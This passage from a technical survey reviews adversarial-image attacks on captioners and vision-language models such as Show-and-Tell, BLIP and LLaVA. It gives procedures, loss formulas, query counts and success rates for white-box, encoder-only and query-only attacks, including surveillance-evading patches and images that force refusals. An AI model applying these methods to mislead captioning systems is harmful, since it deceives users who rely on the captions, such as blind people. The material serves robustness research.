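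The other method uses a structural support vector machine, which treats a whole sentence as one output and is designed to score a correct output higher than every wrong one by a margin. The method fills the gaps in the target caption with the most likely words, then searches for the highest-scoring rival caption, adding a bonus to a rival's score for each fixed word it gets wrong. It changes the image to favour the target over that rival, then repeats the process.

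Xu and colleagues object that Show-and-Fool's derivation drops the softmax normaliser, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one, as if it were constant. The normaliser does change with the image, so dropping it is a flaw in a loss that only maximises the target words' logits. It is not a flaw in the loss behind the 95.8% result, which subtracts one logit from another at the same position, so the normaliser cancels out. They also object that Show-and-Fool compares words one position at a time, always given the target's earlier words, whereas their method compares whole captions. That difference could matter for beam search.

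### Why was Show-and-Tell harder to attack?

GEM succeeded on 99.26% of 5,000 attempts against Show-Attend-and-Tell when the targets were complete captions, using 1,000 images with five targets each. Against Show-and-Tell, it succeeded on only 44.04%. The support vector method had a similar gap, with 98.06% on Show-Attend-and-Tell and 49.24% on Show-and-Tell.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to where the image features enter the decoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell supplies them at every word, so the gradient for the eighth word can pass directly back to the image. Show-and-Tell supplies them only at the start, so that gradient must pass back through every earlier step, and the image has less influence on late words. Success in Show-and-Tell did fall from the first words to the later ones, as this explanation predicts, although an early mistake can also cause errors in the words that follow.

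The captioners' different encoders don't explain the gap in that comparison. Xu and colleagues report in their supplementary material that when they gave Show-and-Tell the same encoder as Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101, the attack's success rate dropped further, to 34.28%. But Show-Attend-and-Tell also has an attention mechanism, and no experiment separated its effect from that of supplying features at every word.

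The 44.04% result does not show that Show-and-Tell resists an attacker with full knowledge, because Show-and-Fool got exact captions from a different trained copy of the same design in 95.8% of cases. Show-and-Fool searched for c separately on each image, whereas Xu and colleagues used one value of λ throughout.

Their results on partial captions show even more clearly how much a success rate can depend on the search. Against Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM's success rate fell from 99.26% with no gaps to 91.54%, 75.90% and 56.04% with one, two and three gaps. Yet they made each partial caption by deleting words from a complete target, so any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one. An attacker could have targeted the complete caption instead and succeeded at least 99.26% of the time.

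The gaps make the attack less likely to succeed because the captioner can fill them with words that make the next fixed word unlikely. In one failed attack, the target was "A … of people playing … game of soccer". The captioner put "soccer" in the second gap, since "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and then could not continue with "game of soccer". The resulting caption was "A small of people playing soccer in a field".

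The three captioners that Xu and colleagues tried could not produce every kind of sentence. In a small test with passive targets such as "A frisbee is played by a young boy on the beach", only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive. None of the three could produce a relative clause such as "a toilet that is white".

### Removing a word or changing only part of the picture

An attacker may want a caption to omit something but stay accurate about everything else. *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) describes attacks that do this by removing chosen words. The omission could be harder for a user to notice than a false sentence, because the remaining words fit what else the user knows about the picture.

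Other attacks limit where the image may change. Kwon and Kim (2022), in *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, confine the perturbation to part of the picture. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, printed a patch for a person to wear in front of a surveillance camera. The patch covered about 5% of the image, and it produced an unrelated caption in 73.1% of cases and hid important words, such as "person", in 92.4%.

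A printed patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never photographed, so Zhang and colleagues optimise it for many scenes and positions. They also simulate the distortions from printing and filming, and smooth the patch's colours. Some captioners first run an object detector to pick out regions of interest. Against these captioners, the attack makes the detector select regions that contain the patch, then increases the decoder's attention to those regions.

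*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks the captioner BLIP with one set of altered squares designed to work on any picture. It computes which parts of the image get the most attention across a batch of photographs, then optimises the pixels there so that BLIP outputs "a picture of a" followed by the chosen word. For inoffensive target words, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on average when it altered seven squares, about 1.2% of the image, and 52% of the time with three. Each word was tested on only 50 images, so one image changes a word's score by two percentage points.

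Patches like these cover little of the picture, but the change inside them can be large and visible, so they are not comparable to Show-and-Fool's perturbations.

### Vision-language models

The vision-language models that now write many captions are much larger than Show-and-Tell, but a white-box attacker can still compute the loss by teacher forcing and follow its gradient. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The budget is normally an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale.

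Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tested OpenFlamingo this way. Their attacker was a third party who posts altered pictures to mislead honest users, like the person with the flooded-street photograph. They measured the untargeted attack with CIDEr, a score that rises as captions match human-written ones more closely and can exceed 100. On MSCOCO, the score fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. For comparison, human captions shuffled at random among the pictures scored about 3.

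The success rate of targeted attacks depended on the target sentence. At 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in the output for 51.66% of images, but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" appeared for only 4%. At 4/255, the figures were 100% and 83.8%.

The targeted attack's success also depended on computing time. In a separate test at 1/255 on 100 images, its success rate was zero after 10 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. The untargeted attack had already halved the CIDEr score after 10 steps, which fits the earlier suggestion that making a caption wrong is far easier than forcing a chosen one.

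Three years later, the widely studied LLaVA-1.5 was no more robust with its standard CLIP encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) reduced its CIDEr score on 500 MSCOCO images from 121.3 to 12.9 with perturbations of up to 4/255. Their targeted attacks with 10,000 steps approached 100% success, though on only 25 images with three target captions each. Replacing the encoder with one trained on adversarial images made the model much more robust, so full knowledge does not guarantee success against every captioner.

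An attacker targeting an assistant must also consider the question that comes with the picture. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised images to produce a fixed response, such as a refusal to help, and then paired them with other questions. The table shows the attack's success with the question used in the attack, similar questions, and questions unrelated to the picture.

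| Victim model | Plain PGD: same, similar, unrelated | Attention Hijacking: same, similar, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2%, 52.0%, 23.8% | 98.0%, 86.0%, 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8%, 34.1%, 3.5% | 97.8%, 97.1%, 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8%, 12.2%, 1.6% | 88.0%, 79.0%, 66.2% |

Wang and colleagues noticed that attacks carried over to a new question when the decoder gave more attention to the image than to the text throughout its response. Their method adds a term to the loss that penalises the image whenever the image-to-text attention ratio falls below a threshold. Computing this term requires the language model's internal attention weights, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

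Another experiment on Qwen2.5-VL had little success even with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model caption 200 images "A coconut." and counted 38 as susceptible. They report that the teacher-forced loss can come close to zero while the model still describes the picture correctly when it generates freely. They attribute this to the language model suppressing the attacker's signal after the encoder passes it on.

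Their measurements are too inconsistent to establish this. They report that "coconut", after "A", ranked exactly 3,488th in the vocabulary for every image, attacked or not. A word at that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, so its loss is above 8 and the average over the three-token target is above 2.7, which is not close to zero. The rank and the reported loss must come from different calculations, and the unchanging rank suggests that its measurement didn't depend on the image. One possible cause of the low success rate is that the first stage of the attack used no text prompt, but the final test did.

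### What a white-box success rate measures

A successful attack proves that a small change exists that makes the captioner fail on that image. A failed attack shows only that this particular search didn't find one. For a given captioner, goal and budget,

share of images that some allowed change can defeat ≥ success rate of any attack tried

White-box results are therefore lower bounds on the worst case, and these bounds can be loose. In the table for Qwen2.5-VL, plain PGD alone gives 26.8%, when at least 88% was possible. Untargeted tests have the same problem. Malik and colleagues measured a CIDEr score of 48.6 for one hardened version of LLaVA under a single attack at 8/255. The score fell to 17.9 when they used several reference captions and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

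White-box tests are most useful to developers because attackers who know less can't do better under the same limits. If a captioner withstands strong and varied white-box attacks, developers have some grounds for confidence, but a low success rate from one short run gives them very little.

The bound is a much weaker guide to practical risk, which also depends on whether an attacker can get the weights, as they can for NVDA's offline captioner but not for Google's, and on whether the optimised pixels reach the model intact. A 95.8% success rate on a local copy of Show-and-Tell can't be used to estimate an attacker's chances against a hosted service.

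## What if the attacker knows only the image encoder?

An attacker who has the encoder but not the decoder can't compute the probability of any caption. This attacker can still alter a picture until the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a different picture. In a plain captioner, the features are all that the decoder receives from the image, so it should then describe the different picture. An untargeted attack needs no second picture and simply moves the features as far as possible from where they began. With f for the encoder, x for the original image and x_t for the target image:

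targeted: choose δ to minimise distance(f(x + δ), f(x_t))

untargeted: choose δ to maximise distance(f(x + δ), f(x))

The gradient for a white-box attack has one factor from the decoder and one from the encoder. An attacker who knows only the encoder replaces the decoder's factor with one from the distance between the image's features and those of a target image. Suppose an encoder outputs only two features, with invented values of (0.9, 0.1) for a photograph of a stop sign and (0.1, 0.9) for a photograph of a teddy bear. The squared distance between them is 1.28. If the attacker alters the stop-sign photograph until its features are (0.2, 0.8), it falls to 0.02. The attacker can do this without knowing how the decoder turns features into the word "bear".

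If the features match exactly, a decoder that uses greedy or beam search must output the same caption for both pictures. But the attacker doesn't need an exact match, because many other feature values would also produce "a brown bear". A white-box attacker can aim for whichever of these are easiest to reach. An encoder-only attacker doesn't know which differences the decoder would ignore, so they have to reduce all of them.

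### Which features does the decoder receive?

Show-and-Tell's encoder, Inception-v3, began as an image classifier whose last layer scores each label. When Chen and colleagues attacked only the label, they always changed it, but the caption changed with it for only 22.4% of the images with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 34.5% with the iterative fast gradient sign method.

Even those figures come from a lenient test on 800 ImageNet photographs. A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the target label or from broader categories up to five levels above it. For "broccoli", the word "food" was enough. Measured by the L2 norm, the more successful attack also changed the images more than five times as much as the other.

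Both attacks targeted the wrong layer, as Aafaq and colleagues pointed out. Show-and-Tell's decoder receives 2,048 numbers from the layer below the label scores. To change the label, an attack only has to make a different score the largest of about 1,000. Many combinations of the 2,048 numbers would do that, including some that otherwise resemble the original photograph's features. Retraining may also have contributed. Show-and-Tell's developers adjusted the encoder during caption training, so attacks computed on the standard classifier would have used slightly different weights.

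### Copying another picture's features

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, attacked the layer that feeds the decoder. With I for the image they were optimising and d for the number of features, they minimised

‖f(I) − f(x_t)‖² / d

The attack started from a blank image and ran for 1,000 steps. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but Show-and-Tell gave 74.0% of them exactly the same caption as the photograph whose features they copied, and Show-Attend-and-Tell did so for 81.0%.

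Noise would be useless to someone who needs an unremarkable picture, so Chaturvedi and Garain also tried a variant called One Image Many Outputs. It starts from an ordinary photograph, in their test a container of food, and alters it to copy the features of 1,000 other photographs in turn. They set no formal limit on the change, but kept it down by taking fewer and smaller steps. They also ran white-box attacks from the same starting photograph:

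| Victim | Attack | Exact captions | Seconds per image | Typical pixel change (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | Show-and-Fool (white-box) | 95.1% | 178 | 0.6 |
| Show-and-Tell | One Image Many Outputs | 56.9% | 8 | 16 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | GEM (white-box) | 77.1% | 21 | 2.4 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Structural support vector machine (white-box) | 82.1% | 19 | 2.0 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | One Image Many Outputs | 50.3% | 8 | 13 |

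The last column shows root-mean-square changes, converted from the paper's average signal-to-noise ratios. The encoder-only attack was faster, but it succeeded less often and altered the picture much more. Chaturvedi and Garain explain that white-box attacks can exploit weaknesses in the decoder as well as the encoder, and can stop as soon as the target caption appears. Their loss, unlike Show-and-Fool's, also has no penalty for distortion, so a more careful encoder-only attack could probably have worked with smaller changes.

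The attack needs the victim's exact encoder. Both captioners had retrained encoders, and Chaturvedi and Garain found that attacking with the public pretrained weights instead lowered the success rate. Images made for one encoder had almost no effect on another. Show-Attend-and-Tell, which uses the VGG16 encoder, produced only 15 different captions for the 1,000 images made for Show-and-Tell, and all 15 fitted the container of food shown in the images.

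Some researchers argue that if a developer has not retrained the encoder, an attacker can prepare one image for each public encoder, and one of them is bound to work. This helps an attacker who can submit several images, but someone who posts a single photograph on a web page still has to guess the encoder.

This attack can work even on an encoder that never gives two images identical features, because the features only have to be similar. Chaturvedi and Garain tested it on i-RevNet, an image classifier whose features determine the image completely. They tried to give a fixed image the label of each of 100 photographs. They succeeded for 86 photographs when they changed the image by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale, and for all 100 when the limit was 10.

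### Training a generator to make the perturbation

Aafaq and colleagues also matched an internal layer, but they trained a generator, a network that outputs the perturbation, instead of optimising each picture separately. The training works as follows:

1. The generator turns a fixed pattern of random noise into a perturbation.
2. The program scales the perturbation by ε, adds it to a source photograph and cuts the pixels back to their valid range.
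3. The encoder, without its classification layer, computes features for the altered photograph and for the target image.
4. The program uses the gradient of the distance between them to improve the altered photograph, subtracts the original, and trains the generator to output the remaining perturbation.

With G for the generator and φ for the output of the chosen layer, the loss for matching the features is

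‖φ(source + ε × G(noise)) − φ(target image)‖²

A separate loss trains the generator to reproduce the improved perturbation. The loss's printed formula takes logarithms of pixel changes, which can be negative, so the code must have rescaled them first.

Aafaq and colleagues trained each generator on all the training photographs from a source class and one randomly chosen image from a target class. Since the generator's only input is fixed noise, each trained generator seems to produce a single perturbation for the whole source class. Such a perturbation is harder to find than one fitted to a single photograph, but an attacker can add it to new photographs of that class with almost no extra computation. The attacker needs many photographs of the source class and must train a new generator for each target.

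The target is an image because the attacker can't calculate the probability of a caption. On Show-and-Tell, with pixel values running from −1 to 1, 31.9% of the altered photographs received exactly the target image's caption at ε = 0.05, and 64.1% did at ε = 0.3. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, the figures were 39.3% and 66.7%. Success rates were higher under looser thresholds for caption similarity. Aafaq and colleagues also compare their attack with the classifier-only attacks, although the experiments differed in more than the layer.

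The two captioners were about equally vulnerable, unlike in the white-box tests by Xu and colleagues. Aafaq and colleagues suggest this is because their attack doesn't need gradients from the decoder. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean test, because at the largest ε the successful images for Show-Attend-and-Tell had changed more, with an average L2 norm of about 10.7 compared with 6.6.

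The size of the decoder made little difference. Aafaq and colleagues built two simple captioners, one with 512 units in its recurrent network and the other with 2,048. At the largest ε, the smaller captioner's CIDEr score fell from 77.0 to 10.1, and the larger one's fell from 67.9 to 8.6.

*Mimic and Fool* presented an attack on a captioner using only its image encoder two years before Aafaq and colleagues described their own attack as the first of this kind.

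### Matching directions instead of distances

In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper went back to optimising each picture separately, this time against the ViT encoder of ViT-GPT2. They criticised the generator approach as computationally demanding and potentially unstable, because two networks that train against each other can fail to converge. The criticism about computation is fair, but the one about instability is less so, because Aafaq and colleagues' second network is a pretrained encoder that doesn't learn along with the generator.

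Lapid and Sipper compared features by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two vectors and not on their length:

CS(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

It ranges from −1 to 1. In the two-feature example, the stop sign and the teddy bear have a cosine similarity of 0.22, and the altered stop sign and the teddy bear have one of 0.99. The attack minimises one of two losses:

untargeted: CS(f(x), f(x + δ)) + λ‖δ‖

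targeted: 1 − CS(f(x_t), f(x + δ)) + λ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm and λ is 0.1. The L-infinity norm of δ must also stay below a limit set between 0.05 and 0.3, so the attack has both a distortion penalty and a fixed budget.

They tested 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned pictures, after removing those that ViT-GPT2 already captioned badly. They measured the results by CLIP score, which is higher when a caption fits its picture better. At a limit of 0.05, the untargeted attack lowered the average score from 0.273 to 0.166. Higher limits didn't consistently lower it further, but the trend is hard to read because the scores before the attack also varied from one limit to the next.

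The targeted attack lowered the score from 0.261 to 0.161 at the same limit. This shows that the new captions fit the original pictures badly, but not that they matched the target. Lapid and Sipper report that the captioner often produced the exact target caption, but they don't say how often.

The attack worked on Hugging Face's hosted copy of ViT-GPT2, which showed that it could succeed without the attacker knowing how the model was deployed. But the hosted captioner contained the same encoder used to compute the attack, so the result is no evidence that the adversarial images would work on a captioner with a different encoder.

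### When a target sentence has to become a picture

An attacker who wants a particular sentence must first find a picture to represent it, usually by giving the sentence to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The attacker copies the generated picture's features, and the captioner turns them back into words. Zeng and colleagues call the meaning that can be lost in these steps "semantic loss".

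In one of their examples, the target sentence was "a man is watching tv". The image generator produced a suitable picture, but the captioner described it as "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". Zeng and colleagues consider this description accurate too. The picture contained more than the target sentence mentioned, and the captioner picked out a different part of it. Even an attacker who matched the picture's features perfectly would get the caption about the hydrant, because

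caption of the altered image = caption of the generated picture, if the features match exactly

Zeng and colleagues also ran Lapid and Sipper's attack on ViT-GPT2 with target sentences. They measured how similar each caption was to its target sentence with METEOR, which compares words, allows for synonyms and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.201 for unaltered images and 0.414 after the attack, but only 0.206 when the attack used CLIP's encoder instead of the victim's.

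They attribute the attack's limit of 0.414 to semantic loss. Their examples show that semantic loss happens, but the features may also have matched imperfectly, and METEOR can give a good paraphrase a low score. One could separate these causes by captioning all the generated pictures directly and comparing the captions with the target sentences. The resulting score would show how well the attack could do with perfectly matched features.

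An attacker can reduce semantic loss by generating many images from the same sentence and keeping one that the captioner describes as intended. This requires either a few queries to the victim or a guess based on another captioner. The loss doesn't arise if the attacker starts from a target image and accepts whatever caption it receives, as in the experiments by Aafaq and colleagues and by Lapid and Sipper.

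CLIP's training gives matching texts and images similar features, so an attacker could move the image's features directly towards those of the sentence, without using a target picture. This may not work against many vision-language models, because CLIP compares images with text through a single summary vector that these models don't pass to their language model.

### Encoder-only attacks on vision-language models

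CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and outputs one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector called the class token. LLaVA passes only the patch vectors to its language model. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore targets the patch vectors, altering the picture to minimise the cosine similarity between the original vectors and the new ones. The attack is untargeted and uses no text, labels or queries.

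The table shows CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO at two L-infinity budgets. The last row comes from *PA-Attack*, a later attack by the same group (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Features attacked | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| Class token only | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| Class token and patches | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Patches only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Patches, as in *PA-Attack* | 6.1 | 4.1 |

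As in the classifier-only experiment, the attack works better when it changes the features that the decoder receives. Adding the class token to the loss made the attack weaker, presumably because part of the small perturbation budget went into changing a vector that LLaVA doesn't use.

The distance measure mattered just as much. When the attack used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score at 4/255 fell only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate on a few features, which the projector between the encoder and the language model may largely ignore.

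They also prove that a linear projector can't cancel the attack. If W is the projector's matrix and σ is the smallest factor by which W can stretch or shrink a vector, then

size of change after the projector ≥ σ × size of change in the patch vectors

As long as σ is above zero, some of the change reaches the language model. The proof doesn't show that the caption will change, and it doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them. The evidence for the attack is therefore mainly experimental.

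In those experiments, the attacker lost little by not having the decoder. At 4/255, two white-box attacks lowered the same model's score to 13.1 and 3.1, compared with 7.1 for the encoder-only attack. Mei and colleagues report that the white-box attacks took 25.5 and 41.9 hours of computing time on the full test set, while their own took 8.5 hours. Lacking the decoder hurt Chaturvedi and Garain's attack much more, probably because their goal was harder. Almost any severe disturbance of the features will make a caption wrong, but producing a chosen caption requires particular features.

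*PA-Attack* starts from the observation that simply pushing features away from their original values tends to change only a few patches. It therefore gives the attack somewhere to go. The program computes features for 3,000 photographs, sorts them into 20 groups and averages each group into a prototype. For each picture, it picks the least similar prototype and maximises

Σ over patches j of weight_j × [cosine(new features_j, prototype_j) − cosine(new features_j, original features_j)]

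The weights are largest for the patches that the encoder's class token attends to most. This attention shifts as the picture changes, so the program recalculates the weights after 50 steps and then runs another 100.

The improvement for captions is modest, and some of it comes from the extra steps. With 150 steps, the plain patch attack reduced the CIDEr score at 4/255 by 94.8%, and the complete method by 96.5%. There was little room for improvement, since even random human captions score about 3. The gain was larger for questions about text in pictures, where the plain attack reduced accuracy by 77.9% and the complete method by 86.3%.

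These attacks also damage captions more than answers to general questions. *VEAttack* at 4/255 cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score by 94%, but cut its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, by only about half. Mei and colleagues found that the language model attended more to the image when captioning and more to the wording of the question when answering. Some questions can be answered with hardly any use of the picture. Chaturvedi and Garain tested an older question-answering model that gave the same answer for a blank image as for the real one on 1,707 of 5,208 questions. In an assistant such as Be My AI, the opening description is therefore probably more vulnerable to these attacks than the answers that follow.

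### Do captioners still use public encoders unchanged?

Researchers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the system. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) says that one of the main current uses of encoders trained on images and text is as the frozen front end of a vision-language model. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) also mainly tests frozen encoders, because further training would make it harder to tell which encoder had the better features to begin with. That reason doesn't apply to a company building a captioner, so these papers are weak evidence about whether commercial products freeze their encoders.

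The popular encoders are also changing. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), CLIP-style encoders are the most common, but many later models use SigLIP, which has a different training loss. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders paired with language models, and versions of SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, take the first six places. The CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, which *VEAttack* and *PA-Attack* target, comes 25th. SigLIP2 is also public, so the change doesn't stop encoder-only attacks, but the attacker now has more encoders, sizes and input resolutions to choose from.

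*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* suggests that adversarial images made with a known encoder also work on other models with the same encoder architecture, but a shared architecture may not be enough. Mei and colleagues computed attacks on the original CLIP encoder and tried them on versions of LLaVA-1.5 with retrained CLIP encoders of the same architecture. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced the CIDEr score to 3.7 with the original encoder. The score under attack was 92.2 with the retrained TeCoA encoder (88.3 on unaltered images) and 100.4 with the retrained FARE encoder (102.4 on unaltered images). TeCoA probably scored higher under attack because the attacked images were a smaller sample than the unaltered ones.

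TeCoA and FARE are encoders retrained specifically to resist adversarial images, so ordinary retraining may protect a captioner much less. The size of this difference matters to anyone attacking a commercial captioner, because an attacker who has only the public version of an encoder that was later retrained is working with a surrogate model.

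## What if the attacker can only submit images and read the captions?

An attacker without access to the captioner's internals can still search by trial and error. They alter the picture, submit it, read the caption, and keep the change if the caption got closer to what they want. These attacks have made captioners write sentences the attacker chose, but they can take thousands of queries per image. They work best when the chosen sentence uses words that the captioner already produces for altered copies of the picture.

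### Why the search is hard

A 256 by 256 colour picture has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. With one gradient computation, a white-box attacker learns how each value affects the loss. An attacker with score access could measure the same effects by raising one value slightly, submitting the picture and noting how the probabilities changed, but a single step would take 196,608 queries. With text-only access, the attacker would learn nothing from nearly all of those queries because they would return the original caption.

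Text-only attackers get more information from each caption by scoring its similarity to the target sentence. They usually pass both through a public text encoder, such as CLIP's, and compute the cosine similarity of the two results. The score can reveal partial progress, for example when one word of the target appears, but it changes only when the caption does. If the captioner samples its words at random, the score can change even when the image hasn't.

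Zhao and colleagues use this number to estimate a gradient in the second stage of their attack. They add many random noise patterns δₙ to the current image x, query the victim with each result, and average the patterns according to how much each one helped:

estimated direction = average over n of [S(x + σδₙ) − S(x)] × δₙ / σ

Here S is the similarity between the victim's caption and the target sentence, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A noise pattern that leaves the caption unchanged contributes zero. The search therefore depends on a starting image where a little noise is enough to change a word. The first stage of the attack is meant to supply that image.

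The queries may add little even then. When Zeng and colleagues ran both stages against ViT-GPT2, the second stage raised the average METEOR score by less than 0.02, whether the first stage used the victim's own encoder or CLIP's.

### Differential evolution

Most text-only attacks on captioners avoid gradients altogether and use differential evolution, which improves a whole population of altered pictures at once:

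1. Make the population by adding different random changes to the original picture.
2. For each candidate, build a mutant by taking one picture from the population and adding a fraction of the difference between two others.
3. Mix the two, taking each pixel value from the mutant with a set probability and otherwise from the candidate.
4. Submit the mixed picture and score its caption.
5. Keep the better of the mixed picture and the candidate, then repeat from step 2.

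Suppose a pixel's value is 120, 130 and 124 in three of the pictures, and the fraction is 0.7. The mutant's value is 120 + 0.7 × (130 − 124) = 124.2. As the pictures in the population become more alike, these differences shrink, so the search automatically takes smaller steps.

Each new picture requires one query, so the total number of queries is roughly the population size times the number of rounds. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) gives the same product as the maximum number of queries for its evolutionary attack on image classifiers. That attack uses the classifier's scores, whereas with access only to text, many comparisons in step 5 are ties. Zeng and colleagues keep the new picture when there is a tie, so the population can keep changing while the caption stays the same.

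### How Ask, Attend, Attack works

Zeng and colleagues named their attack after its three stages. In the Ask stage, the attacker picks a topic, such as "animal" or "photograph", and differential evolution alters copies of the picture to move their captions towards that topic. The program collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions of the pictures it keeps, and the attacker writes a target sentence from these words. The topic "animal" yielded about 90 words when pixel values changed by an average of 25, presumably on the 0–255 scale, and about 51 when they changed by an average of 10.

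The Attend stage decides where to alter the picture. The attacker can't see the victim's attention, so Zeng and colleagues use ResNet-50, a public image classifier, as a surrogate. CLIP's text encoder finds the classifier's category closest to the target sentence. Grad-CAM then maps how much each part of the picture supports that category, from 0 to 1. The map sets how far each pixel value may start from its original. Where the map is zero, every picture in the population has the same pixel value, so the differences between them are zero and the search never changes that pixel.

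The Attack stage evolves 40 candidates towards the target sentence. Each mutant also moves towards the best picture found so far:

mutant = candidate + 0.7 × (random picture 1 − random picture 2) + 0.7 × (best picture − candidate)

With an average change of 25, the captions scored 0.696 on METEOR for ViT-GPT2 and 0.855 for Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with about 0.2 for captions of unaltered pictures. Without the attention map, the scores were 0.541 and 0.642, so the choice of region helped considerably.

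These are large perturbations. The map averages between 0.3 and 0.4, and the program scales up the starting changes to compensate, so values in the most important regions can start 60 to 80 steps from the original. Changes that large probably help because they are big enough to alter the caption, which gives the search something to compare. When Zeng and colleagues limited the average change to 15, the score on ViT-GPT2 fell to 0.556.

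### How many queries does it take?

Against ViT-GPT2, with the larger budget, the Attack stage needed 46.47 rounds on average to reach its best result. At 40 candidates per round, that is about 1,860 queries, or 1,900 including the starting population. The standard deviation was 37 rounds, so an image one standard deviation above the average would take about 3,400 queries.

Ask adds 40 queries for each of its rounds, which could be a large addition, judging by the timings. One round with 40 candidates took 1.14 seconds, so 46 rounds should take less than a minute, but the whole attack took 151 seconds to reach a CLIP similarity of 0.951. If similar rounds filled all of that time, the attack would have made about 5,300 queries.

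Zeng and colleagues also tried less demanding searches, but the captions matched the target less closely. In one example, the similarity between caption and target stalled at 0.8 with 10 candidates and 0.9 with 20, while 40 or more produced the exact target caption. A genetic algorithm, a related method that combines good candidates, finished in about 15 rounds but reached a METEOR score of only 0.327.

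### Is AICAttack black-box?

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) also combines an attention map with differential evolution, but it is untargeted and changes only a few hundred pixels. The attention map gives each pixel a weight for each word of the caption. The attack adds up each pixel's weights and keeps the half of the picture with the highest totals. It then searches that half for the pixels and new colours that most lower the caption's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written captions. Each colour value can change by up to 50.

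Li and colleagues tested the attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, altering 500 pixels, and on BLIP, altering 1,000. They also ran a version that picks pixels at random. The table shows results on MSCOCO using BLEU-2, which scores matching words and word pairs up to a maximum of 1.

| Victim | BLEU-2 on clean images | Drop with random pixels | Drop with attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.504 | 0.179 | 0.188 |
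| BLIP | 0.489 | 0.073 | 0.104 |

An accurate paraphrase can have little overlap with the human captions, so a lower BLEU score doesn't prove that a caption is false. The search also optimises the same kind of score that the experiment reports. The size of the effect is uncertain because two experiments gave very different results, for no obvious reason. The attack lowered the BLEU-1 score of Show-Attend-and-Tell by 12.7 points out of 100 in the main test, but in a later experiment on retraining it lowered the score of a model with the same clean result by 59.1 points.

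Li and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but whether it is depends on where the attention map comes from. The paper takes the map from "an image captioning network, such as" Show-Attend-and-Tell, which is also one of the two victim models. Li's doctoral thesis on the same attack, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models* (2025), refers to attention maps "from the captioning model", which seems to mean the victim itself.

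Show-Attend-and-Tell computes its attention inside the decoder, where a user who receives only captions can't see it. If the attack on this captioner used the victim's own attention map, it was not text-only. The attack on BLIP was text-only if the map came from Show-Attend-and-Tell as a surrogate rather than from BLIP itself. The two descriptions don't make clear which model supplied the map.

The version with random pixels avoids this problem because it needs no map. It did almost as well on Show-Attend-and-Tell, which is decent evidence that a text-only attacker can damage that model's captions. On BLIP, the map made more difference, so its source matters more.

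Li and colleagues stress that their search needs only five rounds, compared with 30 for two gradient methods. This comparison makes the attack look more efficient than it is, because each round of evolution takes one query per candidate. They treat the population size as adjustable, and five rounds would take 200 queries with 40 candidates or 2,000 with 400.

### Querying vision-language models

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, a text-only attack on larger models that alters a few squares of the picture. HardPatch divides the picture into 49 squares, blacks out each one in turn, and ranks them by how much the model's text changes. It then fills the most sensitive square with noise, tries 200 random variations, and shifts the noise in the average direction of the variations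 that brought the text closer to the target. After 100 such steps, it can move on to another square, up to four in total.

With the target "Unknown", the attack raised the similarity between LLaVA-1.5's captions of MSCOCO images and the target from 0.479 to 0.841. The untargeted attack reduced the similarity to the model's original caption from 1 to 0.574. Ai and colleagues checked whether the attack worked only by covering important objects. Across their tasks, blacking out the squares without adding noise left LLaVA-1.5's text at 0.916 similarity to the original, so the noise caused most of the effect.

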